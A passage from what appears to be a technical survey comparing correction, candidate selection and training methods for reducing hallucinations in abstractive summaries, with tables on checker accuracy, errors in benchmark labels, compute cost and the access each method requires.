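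A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on the original 100 summaries produced 2.60 hallucinations per summary, and one trained on the corrected versions produced 1.55. Both omitted about the same number of key facts (3.77 and 3.73), so the second model did not reduce hallucinations simply by leaving out more content. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 20 test cases and the counts varied widely.

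GPT-4 showed a similar pattern when its prompt contained five example summaries. It averaged 0.70 hallucinations with the original examples, 0.40 with corrected ones, and 0.45 with no examples. Correcting the examples therefore mainly eliminated the extra hallucinations that the original ones had caused.

### Training a model to imitate selected summaries

Selection can also supply training data. In their 2023 work on ranking and lookahead, Wan and colleagues had a "teacher", an ordinary BART summariser with one of these methods added, write a summary for every training article. They then trained a "student", a fresh BART model, with the loss

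−log p(reference | x) − λ log p(teacher's summary | x),

where x is the article and λ is 1. The student therefore learns equally from the human reference and the teacher's summary. When it writes, it just takes the most probable token at each step.

The process can repeat, with the student generating new candidates by beam search, a checker picking the best, and a new student learning from those. The table shows the XSum results when the teacher uses ranking. BS-Fact measures how close a summary's meaning is to the source's, and the error rate comes from Goyal and Durrett's checker.

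| Model | BS-Fact | Error rate | QuestEval | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART, most probable token | 89.3 | 65.4 | 36.5 | 36.2 |
| Teacher (beam search and ranking) | 90.2 | 56.3 | 38.0 | 36.5 |
| Student, round 1 | 89.8 | 58.8 | 37.5 | 36.6 |
| Student, round 2 | 90.2 | 54.0 | 38.1 | 36.0 |
| Student, round 5 | 91.1 | 45.9 | 40.4 | 33.6 |

The first student kept about 73% of the teacher's reduction in the error rate, while a student of the lookahead teacher kept 57%. By the second round, the student outperformed the original ranking teacher, though only barely on BS-Fact and QuestEval. Repetition helps because training on the summaries selected by the ranker makes better summaries more probable, so the next ten candidates are better even before ranking.

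The later rounds are harder to judge because ROUGE-L fell by three points between rounds one and five, which could mean fewer guessed details, less useful content or more copying. This teacher ranked candidates by BS-Fact alone, and a summary can score well on BS-Fact by reusing the source's words. Wan and colleagues had people rate the teachers' decoding methods but not the students, so there is no human evidence that the round-five summaries are better.

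The teacher was also weaker than it could have been. Ranking by the combination of four checkers cut the error rate to 51.5 and raised QuestEval to 40.1 without any training. The students took three rounds to match that error rate and five to match that QuestEval score. Part of the combination's lead is circular, however, because both scores come from checkers in the combination.

### Learning from people's edits

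When people correct a model's drafts as part of their job, they produce training data at little extra cost. Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, used drafts from an app that records medical visits and writes notes, which doctors and scribes then edited. Their method, SALT, lines up each draft with its edited version and treats the words differently depending on what the editor did:

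- For words the editor kept or added, the loss is −log p, as in ordinary training.
- For words the editor removed or replaced, it is the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), which Huang and colleagues later applied to words that GPT-4o had marked.

Suppose the draft is "patient takes one aspirin daily" and the doctor changes it to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". Training reinforces "patient" and "aspirin", makes "doesn't want to take" more likely, and makes "takes", "one" and "daily" less likely.

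The training set had 1,279 edited summaries of parts of visits, from seven doctors. Training on the edited versions alone gave a ROUGE-1 of 57.8 against new edited summaries, and SALT raised it to 58.4. SALT's summaries also contained about 5% fewer of the words that editors had removed from drafts. Training with only the drafts cut those words by 17%, but it also cut the words that editors had added by 18%.

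Training on the edits made the model worse at its original task. With SALT, its ROUGE-1 on that task fell from 36.1 to 34.8. Mixing in older examples fixed this. For those examples, Yao and colleagues treated the existing reference summaries as edits of the model's drafts, which also provides more training data when real edits are scarce.

With a small GPT-2 model trained on the same edits, SALT reached a ROUGE-1 of 39.4, against 37.9 for DPO. The researchers argue that DPO suits edits poorly because it penalises the whole rejected draft, even though most of its words also appear in the edited version. This may not hold more widely, since Ye and colleagues got their best results from DPO on nearly identical summaries, using larger models and a faithfulness score. SALT's scores mostly measure similarity to the editors' wording, and editors change wording for taste as well as accuracy.

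The same kind of data can also train a corrector. Lee and colleagues found that their prompted editors performed about as well as a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on human-edited summaries. A hospital with edited notes could therefore use them to train either a corrector or a summarizer, but neither study tests which would help more.

### Edits from a language model

Patient privacy makes real edits hard to share, so some researchers have a language model imitate the editor. In *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization*, Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT make reference summaries worse and used the results as rejected summaries for DPO. Llama 2's factuality score, as judged by GPT-4, was 6.35 with ordinary training and 6.65 with DPO, while GPT-2's rose from 5.09 to 5.49.

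*SYNFAC-EDIT* tested this against the opposite method, in which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 edits a model's faulty summary to improve it and the edited version becomes the chosen one. A doctor and two medical students compared ten summaries before and after editing, and preferred GPT-4's edited version only 27% of the time and GPT-3.5's 33%. GPT-4 was much better at adding useful information than at removing errors.

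GPT-2 nevertheless benefited from these pairs. When trained on GPT-4's edits with SALT, it won 74% of comparisons on factual accuracy against ordinary training. Llama 2, however, did clearly worse than with ordinary training. The faulty summaries came from a smaller model, and the researchers suggest that the corrections were too simple to teach Llama 2 anything. Damaged references worked for both models, and Llama 2 trained on them with SALT also won 74% of its comparisons.

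The hospital study avoided this mismatch by having each model revise its own drafts, so the rejected summaries contained the model's own mistakes. That could explain why corrected summaries helped in that study but not in this one, though the two studies also used different models, editors and data.

### What the designs can and cannot show

Of these experiments, only Fabbri's and Li's treat correction and training as alternatives, and their results conflict. Each result is specific to one filter and one corrector, and a milder filter or a better corrector could reverse it.

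The hospital and distillation experiments instead address whether a developer who already has a corrector or a ranker should also train on its output, and they suggest that this is worth trying. They cannot show that training would do as well without the corrector, since there would then be no refined summaries to learn from.

They also leave out the obvious combination of training and correction. The hospital team did not run its detector and refinement on summaries from the DPO model, which might have removed some of the 15 remaining hallucinations. Wan and colleagues' later rounds offer indirect evidence that the combination would help. Each new student improved by learning from a ranked selection of the previous student's summaries, so ranking could still pick out better summaries after training.

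A better test would compare four versions of one summariser: unchanged, corrected, trained, and both trained and corrected. People would judge the summaries for faithfulness and content, because a checker used to guide either method would be biased towards that method. If the true rates are 1.25 and 0.75 hallucinations per summary, as the MedCat totals suggest, the test would need about 60 summaries per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If errors cluster as they did for Llama 2, the test would need more than twice as many summaries.

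## Which errors each approach catches, misses and introduces

Before-and-after totals combine the errors a method failed to remove with the new ones it added. For correction, a simple model separates the two. Suppose a share u of a model's summaries is unfaithful. The corrector detects a share r of these and repairs a share s of those it detects. It also raises a false alarm on a share f of the faithful summaries, and each needless edit has a chance d of doing damage. The share of unfaithful summaries after correction is then

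u(1 − r·s) + (1 − u)·f·d.

With illustrative values of u = 10%, r = 0.7, s = 0.6, f = 0.05 and d = 0.2, the original errors survive in 5.8% of summaries and the corrector damages another 0.9%, leaving 6.7% unfaithful. Although the detector finds 70% of the errors and the editor fixes 60% of those it is shown, together they reduce the share of unfaithful summaries by only a third.

Correction reduces the share of unfaithful summaries only if u is greater than f·d / (r·s + f·d), which is 2.3% with these values. If 2% of summaries were initially unfaithful, the same corrector would raise the share slightly, to 2.1%. Some real correctors have a higher threshold. The 2020 BART corrector trained on damaged CNN/DailyMail summaries repaired 11 of 62 unfaithful summaries and made 5 of 441 faithful ones unfaithful. That makes r·s about 0.18 and f·d about 0.011, so it would increase the share of unfaithful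 summaries for any summariser that starts below about 6%. Ordinary beam search on CNN/DailyMail was below that threshold in the human ratings by Wan and colleagues, with 2% of its summaries unfaithful.

With the values above, raising r by one percentage point lowers the share of unfaithful summaries by 0.06 points, while raising the false-alarm rate f by one point increases it by 0.18. False alarms have the larger effect because faithful summaries outnumber unfaithful ones nine to one, so correction has many more chances to introduce an error.

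The formula also fits candidate selection, if s is the chance that the replacement is faithful and d the chance that it is not. Training instead lowers u itself and makes no needless edits, though it can still make summaries worse, such as by dropping content.

### How reliable checkers are now

The values of r and f depend on the checker. Researchers usually combine them into a single number, balanced accuracy, which is (r + 1 − f) / 2.

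The checkers of 2024 were not much better than guessing on hard cases. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve of them, and the best, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 57.7%. The benchmark was meant to be difficult, using articles on which five popular checkers disagreed, and those five were among the twelve tested. Later tests on FaithBench gave higher scores, partly because they used newer checkers and left out the borderline summaries.

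FaithJudge, which uses human-marked examples, reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. The counts behind that score allow a more realistic calculation. According to Tamber and colleagues, FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 summaries with an unwanted hallucination and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 sound ones, so r was 0.81 and f was 0.13. With the other values as before, a corrector that relied on it would leave 7.5% of summaries unfaithful, compared with 6.7% in the first example, even though FaithJudge finds more of the errors. About 60% of its warnings would be false alarms. FaithJudge would probably do better on ordinary articles than on these, but the example shows that a high balanced accuracy does not guarantee a useful corrector.

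Newer checkers do better on LLM-AggreFact, a broader benchmark that combines 11 datasets in which people judged whether a document supports a claim. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give a verdict and explain it, then tested the model on a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact and one further dataset. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims.

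| Checker | All 12 datasets | CNN/DailyMail summaries | XSum summaries | Meeting summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 80.7 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 77.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 84.4 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 91.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 79.8 |
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 84.9 | 79.0 | 87.2 |

FaithLens and GPT-5.2 score about the same overall, but GPT-5.2 scores 15 points lower on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail. Most XSum errors are details that the source article doesn't contain. Many of these details are plausible or even true, which may be why a model with wide knowledge misses the errors.

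Progress on the original version of LLM-AggreFact has been slow. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy was 77.4%. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports 78.1% for a model with only 1 billion parameters that reasons before it answers, and 57.5% for the same model trained to answer directly. *GauntletScore* (November 2026) reached 79.5%, with 76.5% on CNN/DailyMail summaries, 75.0% on XSum summaries and 60.0% on experts' questions.

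Checkers with similar averages can also score very differently on individual datasets. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) compares Jev, a verifier that generates no text, with Astra, a frontier language model. Their averages on LLM-AggreFact differ by 0.6 points, but Jev scored 48.7 on the CNN/DailyMail summaries and Astra 68.8, while on experts' questions Jev scored 60.5 and Astra 46.1. The individual scores are rough because each dataset contributed only about 45 claims, but it would still be unwise to choose a checker for summaries by its overall average.

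The prompt can matter as much as the model. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5-mini produced 68 false alarms and 10 misses with one prompt, and 11 false alarms and 21 misses on the same outputs with another. The second prompt would usually suit a corrector better, because false alarms do a lot of harm when most summaries are sound. The first might be better for a hospital that sends every flagged summary to a doctor.

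None of these scores shows which kinds of error a checker misses. *CHI* (2026) points out that a summary with three wrong names can get the same faithfulness score as one with three wrong numbers, although the two need different repairs. FaithLens explains its verdicts but does not sort errors into types, because the available datasets have no common scheme for doing so. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) did examine misses, and it attributes 73 of 163 to information that was missing or only implied and therefore hard to notice. A checker that looks for unsupported words cannot flag an omission.

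### When the human labels are wrong

All these scores rely on human labels being correct, and there is now good evidence that many labels are too lenient. A summary should count as faithful only if every sentence in it is faithful, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected in *Averaging Bias* that people accept summaries that are mostly right. If one of a summary's three sentences is wrong, the summary scores 0 under the strict rule and 0.67 under an average, and an annotator who goes by overall impression may well pass it.

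Five open language models judged every sentence in four benchmarks, and the human label for each summary was compared with its lowest and average sentence scores. On two of the benchmarks, the human labels tracked the average more closely than the lowest score for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five.

All five models flagged at least one sentence in some summaries that people had labelled faithful. These made up 2% of the faithful-labelled summaries in the CNN/DailyMail part of LLM-AggreFact, 7% and 14% in two other benchmarks, and 40% in the rest of LLM-AggreFact, counting only texts of two or more sentences. An annotator reviewed 78 flagged sentences from a sample of these summaries and found 61 of them unfaithful. The errors included invented content, wrong names, distorted events, exaggerations and statements attributed to the wrong person.

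When a checker correctly flags such a sentence, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm, so the true value of f is probably lower than the published one. The true value of r may be lower too, because benchmarks test checkers only on the errors that people noticed, which are likely the easier ones. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a checker can rank higher by being as lenient as the annotators, and that a model trained on their labels may become lenient too.

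*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check summaries from two older benchmarks, SummEval and QAGS-C. The models agreed with the original labels 86% to 89% of the time. Two of the researchers then re-judged cases in which a model and the label disagreed. In a sample of 100 from SummEval, both models had found a hallucination in 34 summaries that were labeled faithful, and the researchers agreed with the models on all 34. With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2%, and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%.

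Those gains are probably too large. The two researchers could see the models' explanations, which may have swayed them, and they did not re-examine summaries on which both models and the label agreed. When they could not settle a case, the deciding vote included the models' own verdicts. The study is more useful for showing how GPT-5 Mini errs. For 11 QAGS-C summaries, only GPT-5 Mini found no hallucination, and the researchers overruled it every time. Its weakness is therefore a low r, meaning that it misses hallucinations. Gemini flagged more summaries and was usually right when it alone flagged one.

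### What entity correction cannot reach

A corrector that changes only names and numbers will miss some errors, however good its checker is. Chen and colleagues measured how many errors such a corrector would miss, using 500 XSum reference summaries in which Maynez and colleagues had marked the hallucinations. The table gives percentages of these 500 summaries.

| Type of error | Any | In a name | In a number |
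|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic | 73.1 | 35.9 | 18.2 |
| Intrinsic | 7.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

At most 54.1% of the references contain an unsupported name or number, so at least 19% have an extrinsic error that involves neither. At least two-thirds of the intrinsic errors are out of reach.

The next table shows how well Chen and colleagues' trained scorer detected unfaithful summaries from four older systems. The first column of figures shows roughly the most the scorer could detect, since it checks only names and numbers.

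| Summariser | Hallucinated summaries with a wrong name or number (%) | Hallucinated summaries detected (%) | Warnings that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 65.5 | 58.4 | 79.9 |
| TConvS2S | 64.3 | 61.9 | 87.8 |
| TranS2S | 80.2 | 57.4 | 81.8 |
| BertS2S | 56.9 | 37.8 | 80.5 |

The scorer came close to its limit for TConvS2S. For BertS2S, the pre-trained system, the limit was lower and the scorer fell further short of it. Better summarisers make fewer mistakes with names, and the remaining ones seem harder to spot.

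The last column looks impressive mainly because between 73% and 79% of these systems' summaries contained a hallucination. Flagging summaries at random would have been right almost as often. If the summariser were usually faithful, most flags from a scorer with the same r and f would be false alarms, and each wrong swap can introduce an intrinsic error.

### What training leaves behind

Training with a checker's score as the reward misses different errors. By majority vote, raters judged 39 of 100 summaries from Roit and colleagues' best reinforcement-learning model to be unsupported. In 28 of these, the fault was a small added detail. Five summaries contradicted the article, and five had major hallucinations.

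The entailment model that supplied the reward had accepted most of the 28. In one case, an article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary described him as the Irish ambassador. Roit and colleagues suggest that the entailment model relies partly on facts it learned in training, so it accepts a familiar fact even when the article doesn't state it. Using this reward may even favour adding facts that both the summariser and the entailment model had already learned.

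Training with a checker also limits what a corrector using the same checker can do afterwards. Suppose again that 10% of summaries are unfaithful and the checker can detect seven-tenths of them. If training removes half the errors, all of them detectable, then 5% of summaries are still unfaithful and the checker can detect only two-fifths of those. A corrector using the same checker would lower the share of unfaithful summaries from 5% to 4.75%. A corrector using an equally good but independent checker, which could still detect seven-tenths of the remaining errors, would lower it to 3.85%. A developer who plans to combine training and correction should therefore use a different checker for each.

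*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* counted errors by type in summaries for hospital patients. Its "unsupported" and "contradicted" items correspond roughly to extrinsic and intrinsic errors.

| Method | Unsupported conditions, procedures and medications | Other unsupported items | Contradicted items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 11 | 10 | 8 |
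| Training on clinicians' summaries | 34 | 16 | 7 |
| Refinement, no detector | 18 | 11 | 2 |
| Refinement with MedCat | 11 | 13 | 1 |
| Refinement with prompted detector | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| DPO on pairs refined with MedCat | 4 | 3 | 8 |

Training on clinicians' summaries more than doubled the number of unsupported items and left contradictions almost unchanged. DPO cut unsupported items from 21 to 7 but did not change the number of contradictions. Refinement with MedCat cut contradictions from 8 to 1, but unsupported items rose slightly, to 24.

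This is odd, because the DPO model was trained on those same refined summaries. One explanation is that DPO made the model generally more likely to mention only what the record documents. Avoiding a contradiction requires comparing a specific statement with the record, which happens in the refinement step but not when a model writes in one pass. The result without a detector fits this explanation, since a second pass over the source was enough to cut contradictions to 2. The result with the prompted detector fits less well, because 5 contradictions remained.

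The counts are also small. Two equally good methods would split nine independent contradictions 8 to 1 or more unevenly about 4% of the time, and more often if errors cluster. If the pattern is real, training a model to be faithful and then refining its summaries would be a good combination, because each method removes errors that the other leaves.

Ye and colleagues trained models with DPO on near-identical pairs and had ChatGPT sort the errors in summaries from before and after training. Errors in nouns, predicates and quantifiers mostly became less common on both XSum and the Reddit posts, and more summaries had no errors. Writing that the ferry sank, when in fact its engine failed, would be a predicate error. A corrector that only swaps names could not fix that, so training does seem to reduce errors that the older correctors miss. But this evidence depends on ChatGPT sorting the errors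 correctly, which is harder than deciding whether a summary has one.

### Additions that are true

Whether a method should have removed the Irish ambassador's title depends on whether true additions are acceptable. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) makes the best case for keeping them. In its main example, an article about asylum seekers refers only to "Mr Juncker", and BART's summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The article doesn't contain the title or the first name, but both help a reader who doesn't know who he is.

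They also found that such additions were common. Five annotators checked the 2,838 names, dates and numbers in 800 of BART's XSum summaries, using Wikipedia and web searches when the article didn't contain the answer.

| Status | Number | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7 |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.5 |
| Unsupported and false, or impossible to confirm | 421 | 14.8 |
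| Intrinsic error | 55 | 1.9 |

Just over half of the added details were true. Maynez and colleagues had found a year earlier that more than 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong, but they judged longer passages as well as single names, and most of their summarisers had no pre-training. BART had learned many facts from its pre-training text, so the details it added were more often true.

Cao and colleagues distinguish true additions from false ones by comparing two probabilities for each detail. One comes from a model given only the rest of the summary, and the other from a model also given the article. The article should provide no extra evidence for a false detail, so the two probabilities should be nearly the same. A simple classifier finds the 20 labelled details with the most similar values and assigns the most common label among them. It correctly classified 91.0% of details as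 true or false, compared with 81.3% for a rule based on whether the detail appears in the article. The researchers then used the classifier in training, penalising only the details it classified as false. They report that this made summaries more factual without increasing copying from the article.

Roit and colleagues take the opposite view, that a model should not add a detail the article does not state, even a correct one. Readers cannot tell true additions from false ones, and a detail can go out of date. Juncker left office in 2019, but a model that adds such details might still call him president when summarizing a later article. In a summary of a contract or a witness statement, even a true addition misreports what the document says.

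Current checkers are too inaccurate to support a compromise in which a corrector removes only harmful additions. When Tamber and colleagues used FaithJudge to sort summaries into three groups, it correctly classified only 10 of the 84 whose worst fault was a benign addition, labelling 51 fully consistent and 23 unwanted. People also find the distinction difficult. Agreement among FaithBench annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for summaries that were clearly sound or clearly faulty, but fell to 0.58 when a middle category for questionable cases was included.

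The choice of rule also changes how the models rank. In the original FaithBench results, 62% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries had an unwanted or questionable hallucination, which put it fifth out of ten. Counting benign additions raised the figure to 84% and moved it down to joint seventh. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate rose only from 54% to 62%, and the model moved from second place to first.

The clinical guidelines make an exception that is easier to apply, because annotators don't need to find out whether the added statement is true. They allow general advice such as "Please take your medications as prescribed", even if it isn't in the doctor's notes, because it makes no claim about the particular patient. A dose, a date or a diagnosis still needs support in the notes.

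## What each approach costs and which outside models it needs

Training a summariser costs money once, while correcting or selecting summaries costs money every time. If F is the cost of building a method and c the cost of each summary, including any checking and editing, then N summaries cost

total = F + N · c.

Training becomes the cheaper option once the number of summaries passes the break-even point,

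N = (F_train − F_post) / (c_post − c_train),

where "post" stands for any method that works on finished or half-finished summaries.

### When training pays for itself

In 2023, Wan and colleagues reported both kinds of cost for one summariser. They timed two slow "teacher" methods, ranking and lookahead, and the student model that learned to imitate each one. Training a student took five hours on eight V100 graphics processors (GPUs), or 40 GPU-hours. Before that, the teacher had to summarise XSum's 204,045 training articles, which took 24 GPU-hours with ranking and 80 with lookahead. Both teachers use ready-made checkers, so F_post is zero.

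| Teacher | Seconds per summary, teacher | Seconds per summary, student | GPU-hours to build the student | Break-even (summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 0.77 | 0.47 | 64 | 768,000 |
| Lookahead | 3.00 | 0.49 | 120 | 172,000 |

The student that replaces ranking takes 230,400 GPU-seconds to build and saves 0.30 seconds per summary. A newsroom that summarises 1,000 articles a day would need just over two years to make up the time spent building the student, but less than six months if it had been using lookahead.

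These figures are rough. Ordinary BART took 0.39 seconds per summary, and the students should be equally fast because they are the same size and generate text the same way. At that speed, the ranking break-even would fall to about 606,000. The labelling times are also lower than the table implies. At 3.00 seconds per article, lookahead would have needed 170 GPU-hours to label the training set, and break-even would be about 301,000.

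A developer without a summariser must train one anyway, so only the labelling is extra work, and the break-even points fall to 288,000 and 115,000. The ranking time appears to cover a single checker. Ranking with all four of the checkers that Wan and colleagues combined would take longer, so a student would break even sooner.

The first student is also slightly less faithful than its teacher. A second round of training closed the gap for ranking, but it would roughly double the building cost and raise the break-even point to about 1.5 million summaries.

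Some correctors take so much compute to build that training a faithful summariser can take less in total, even from the first summary. Fabbri and colleagues' experiments on CompEdit, which deletes unsupported names, each used up to eight A100 GPUs for up to a day, or as much as 192 GPU-hours. CompEdit requires two trained models, while the filtered summariser in the same study needed only a search for names and ordinary training. CompEdit also adds a second pass through a BART model for each summary, whereas filtering adds no compute at that stage. Developers would therefore choose CompEdit because its summaries keep more content, or because they cannot retrain the summariser.

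### From a thousand pairs to a thousand chip-hours

Training methods vary greatly in how much compute they need, and the reinforcement learning of Roit and colleagues is at the high end. One run took about 17 hours on 64 of Google's TPU-v4 chips, or 1,088 chip-hours, and their main search for good settings took 24 runs. Training uses four networks of about 11 billion parameters each: the summariser, its frozen anchor, the entailment model that supplies the reward, and the network that predicts the expected reward.

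A training run with 32 summaries per step for 20,000 steps uses the entailment model to check about 640,000 summaries. Using the same model to choose the best of ten candidates would take as many checks to produce 64,000 final summaries. Training also requires compute to generate the summaries and update two large networks.

Once training ends, the summariser runs without outside models, and it may need less compute than before. Roit and colleagues, for example, could replace beam search with simple sampling. In Wan and colleagues' tests with BART, beam search took about twice as long as choosing the most probable word at each step.

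Ye and colleagues needed far fewer resources. They generated only 1,000 pairs of summaries per model and dataset, and labelled them with two fast checkers. Checkers based on question answering were too slow and would have needed a question-writing model trained on the same kind of text. For the models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, they trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the original weights unchanged.

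Labelling 1,000 articles would take about 13 minutes at the ranking teacher's speed. Each GPU-hour of training then adds 12,000 summaries to the break-even point against ranking, or about 1,400 against lookahead, so the time saved on later summaries would soon make up for a few hours of training. Ye and colleagues had first tried using checker scores directly as rewards, but found that this worked only with a large summariser and a large checker, which made it extremely compute-intensive. They found that smaller models often lost the ability to summarise.

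Training can also save money by making a smaller summariser good enough. On XSum, this training made BART as faithful as a Llama model that had not received it, although BART has less than a seventh as many parameters. The comparison covers only faithfulness, and without further training BART would be a poor substitute for Llama on other kinds of document.

### What correction adds to each summary

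Small correctors add little processing time. Lee and colleagues measured RFEC, which replaces wrong names in a summary with names from the source, at 4,024 summaries a minute on one RTX A5000 GPU, or about 0.015 seconds each. Much of that time went to finding the names rather than correcting them. A BART corrector that rewrites the whole summary processed 933 a minute when given the same evidence as RFEC (two source sentences per summary sentence) and 629 when given the whole article. RFEC was therefore 4.3 to 6.4 times as fast, although Lee and colleagues write that it was eight times as fast. However, RFEC fixed few real errors.

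Prompted language models use far more compute because they process the document again on every call. A pipeline that detects, critiques and refines with a single model calls it once for each sentence in the summary, once more for each sentence it flags, and once to rewrite the summary if it flagged any.

In the debate pipeline of Wan and colleagues, two models judge each sentence. For each flagged sentence, both models write a critique and then choose between the two. The rewriting stage works the same way.

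| Pipeline | Calls if it flags m of n sentences | Three sentences, one flagged | Three sentences, none flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | n + m + 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Debate | at least 2n + 4m + 4 | at least 14 | at least 6 |

Three sentences is a realistic length, since the summaries tested averaged 2.7. The debates add few calls. In the analysis of detection, the two models agreed at once on 751 of 813 sentences, so the average was about 2.2 calls per sentence. On the 50 sentences the models settled after one exchange, their balanced accuracy was 52.7%, close to guessing. A developer might do better to end the debate there and send such sentences to a person. Adding a third model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to the detector increased the number of calls without improving the final summaries.

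Language model providers usually charge by the token, so the price depends largely on how many times a model reads the document. Suppose a document has 5,000 tokens and input costs $1 per million tokens. Reading the document once to summarise it costs half a cent. If one sentence is flagged, correction adds 2.5 cents with one model and at least 7 cents with debate, before counting the output. For 100,000 such summaries, correction adds $2,500 with one model or at least $7,000 with debate to the original $500. Debate therefore costs at least $4,500 more than using one model, and its gain in faithfulness was small and not statistically significant.

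Some designs need fewer calls to a large language model. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, the prompted detector marks every error in the summary at once, so each round takes two calls however many sentences there are. The paper's other detector, MedCat, needs no large language model, so each round takes one call. A small local checker can also replace the detection calls. In Wan and colleagues' tests, MiniCheck did as well as GPT-4o on interview summaries, with a balanced accuracy of 72.8% against 72.1%, but worse on meeting summaries, at 69.8% against 76.5%.

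Selection instead requires generating several summaries for each one returned. Choosing the best of ten samples means writing and checking all ten, and ConSUM writes 80. The document is the same each time, so if a system can reuse its first reading, the added computation goes mainly to generating the extra summaries. Lookahead requires even more computation. With five options at each step, a 20-token summary requires about 100 trial completions, and beam search multiplies that by the number of partial texts it keeps.

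### What access each method requires

Cost matters only if the developer can use the method. The table lists the access each method requires and the outside models it uses, not counting the summariser.

| Method | Outside models while building | Outside models at every summary | Access to the summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trained corrector | A pre-trained model to adapt, and usually an entity finder | The corrector, and usually an entity finder | Its text |
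| Prompted correction | None | One or more language models, sometimes with a separate detector | Its text |
| Choosing among finished summaries | None | One or more checkers | Several candidates |
| Lookahead | None | A checker | Word probabilities and control of each step |
| Backtracking | None | None, or a measure of word meaning | Word probabilities and control of each step |
| Filtering or tagging references | An entity finder or a checker | None | Weights |
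| Loss truncation | None, or an entity finder | None | Weights |
| Contrastive training | Models that paraphrase and damage references | None | Weights |
| Penalising marked words | A language model to mark them | None | Weights |
| Reinforcement learning | A checker | None | Weights |
| DPO | Usually a checker, a detector or a model that adds errors | None | Weights |
| Imitating selected summaries | A checker | None | Weights |

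Developers who use a closed model through a provider see only its text, so they can use only the first three methods. They can train the model only if the provider offers training and accepts the type of data the training method needs. For example, DPO requires pairs of summaries, and reinforcement learning requires a reward for each new summary.

They could also switch to an open model and train it. In the small test in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, the trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model had fewer than half as many hallucinations as GPT-5 with a plain prompt. But clinicians rated GPT-5 higher for coherence (4.73 against 4.28) and fluency (4.73 against 4.05). The study did not try refinement on GPT-5, although refinement needs only a model's text and might have narrowed the gap in hallucinations.

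Methods that run on the owner's machines are better suited to private documents. A hospital that corrects summaries with an outside language model must send it every patient's record. If the hospital uses an outside model to mark errors in training data, it sends only the records in the training set. If it marks them with local checkers, such as the two that Ye and colleagues used, it sends none. But training has its own privacy risk, because language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data.

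Correction can also run locally, but the quality depends heavily on the model. When Wan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 8B on interview summaries, balanced accuracy at detecting errors fell from 72.1% to 62.2%. Given sentences that people had already marked as faulty, Llama identified the right error 67.2% of the time, compared with 95.1% for GPT-4o. Open models have improved since then, so a hospital should test a current one before deciding it has to send records elsewhere.

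### How long the reader waits

The number of calls is a poor guide to delay, because some calls can run at the same time. A detector can judge all the sentences of a summary at once, so a pipeline with one model takes three steps in a row (detect, critique and refine), however long the summary is. Debate takes at least five, because the models must write their critiques and rewrites before they can choose between them. Editing in several rounds is slower, because each round must wait for the previous one to finish. Five rounds with a critic and an editor could take ten steps.

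Candidate selection takes two steps if the model can write all its candidates in parallel. Lookahead must finish its trial completions before choosing each word, which is why it took 3.00 seconds in Wan and colleagues' timings, compared with 0.49 seconds for the student model trained to imitate it.

Correction also delays the first word the reader sees. A trained summariser can display its text as it writes, but a corrector must wait for a complete draft, which the reader should not see if it may contain errors. This delay matters to a customer service agent who wants a summary as a call ends, but hardly matters to an archive that processes documents overnight, where total cost is the main concern. Lee and colleagues measured RFEC's speed on large batches, so their result does not show how long a single summary would take.

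### Replacing the summariser

Faithfulness training changes the weights of one model, so it is lost when a developer moves to a new base summariser. The break-even calculation should therefore count only the summaries written before the change. At 1,000 summaries a day and a new model every six months, each model writes about 180,000 summaries. That is just enough for a student model distilled from lookahead to break even, but less than a quarter of what one distilled from ranking needs.

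The source documents, the checkers and the training program remain useful when the developer switches to a new model. If the method needs only 1,000 pairs, as Ye and colleagues' does, the developer can generate another set from the new model. Reusing the old pairs is riskier, because they show mistakes that the new model may not make.

A corrector can stay in place when the summariser changes. Fabbri and colleagues trained CompEdit on reference summaries rather than any particular summariser's output, and they applied it unchanged to XSum summaries from several older systems. In the table, supported links are the grammatical links between words that Goyal and Durrett's checker accepts. The last column is for the ReDRESS reviser.

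| Summariser | Entity precision, before | Entity precision, CompEdit | Supported links (%), before | Supported links (%), CompEdit | Supported links (%), ReDRESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniLM | 60.6 | 80.7 | 83 | 89 | 90 |
| FASum | 71.0 | 89.3 | 71 | 77 | 88 |
| TConvS2S | 70.6 | 88.1 | 72 | 79 | 88 |
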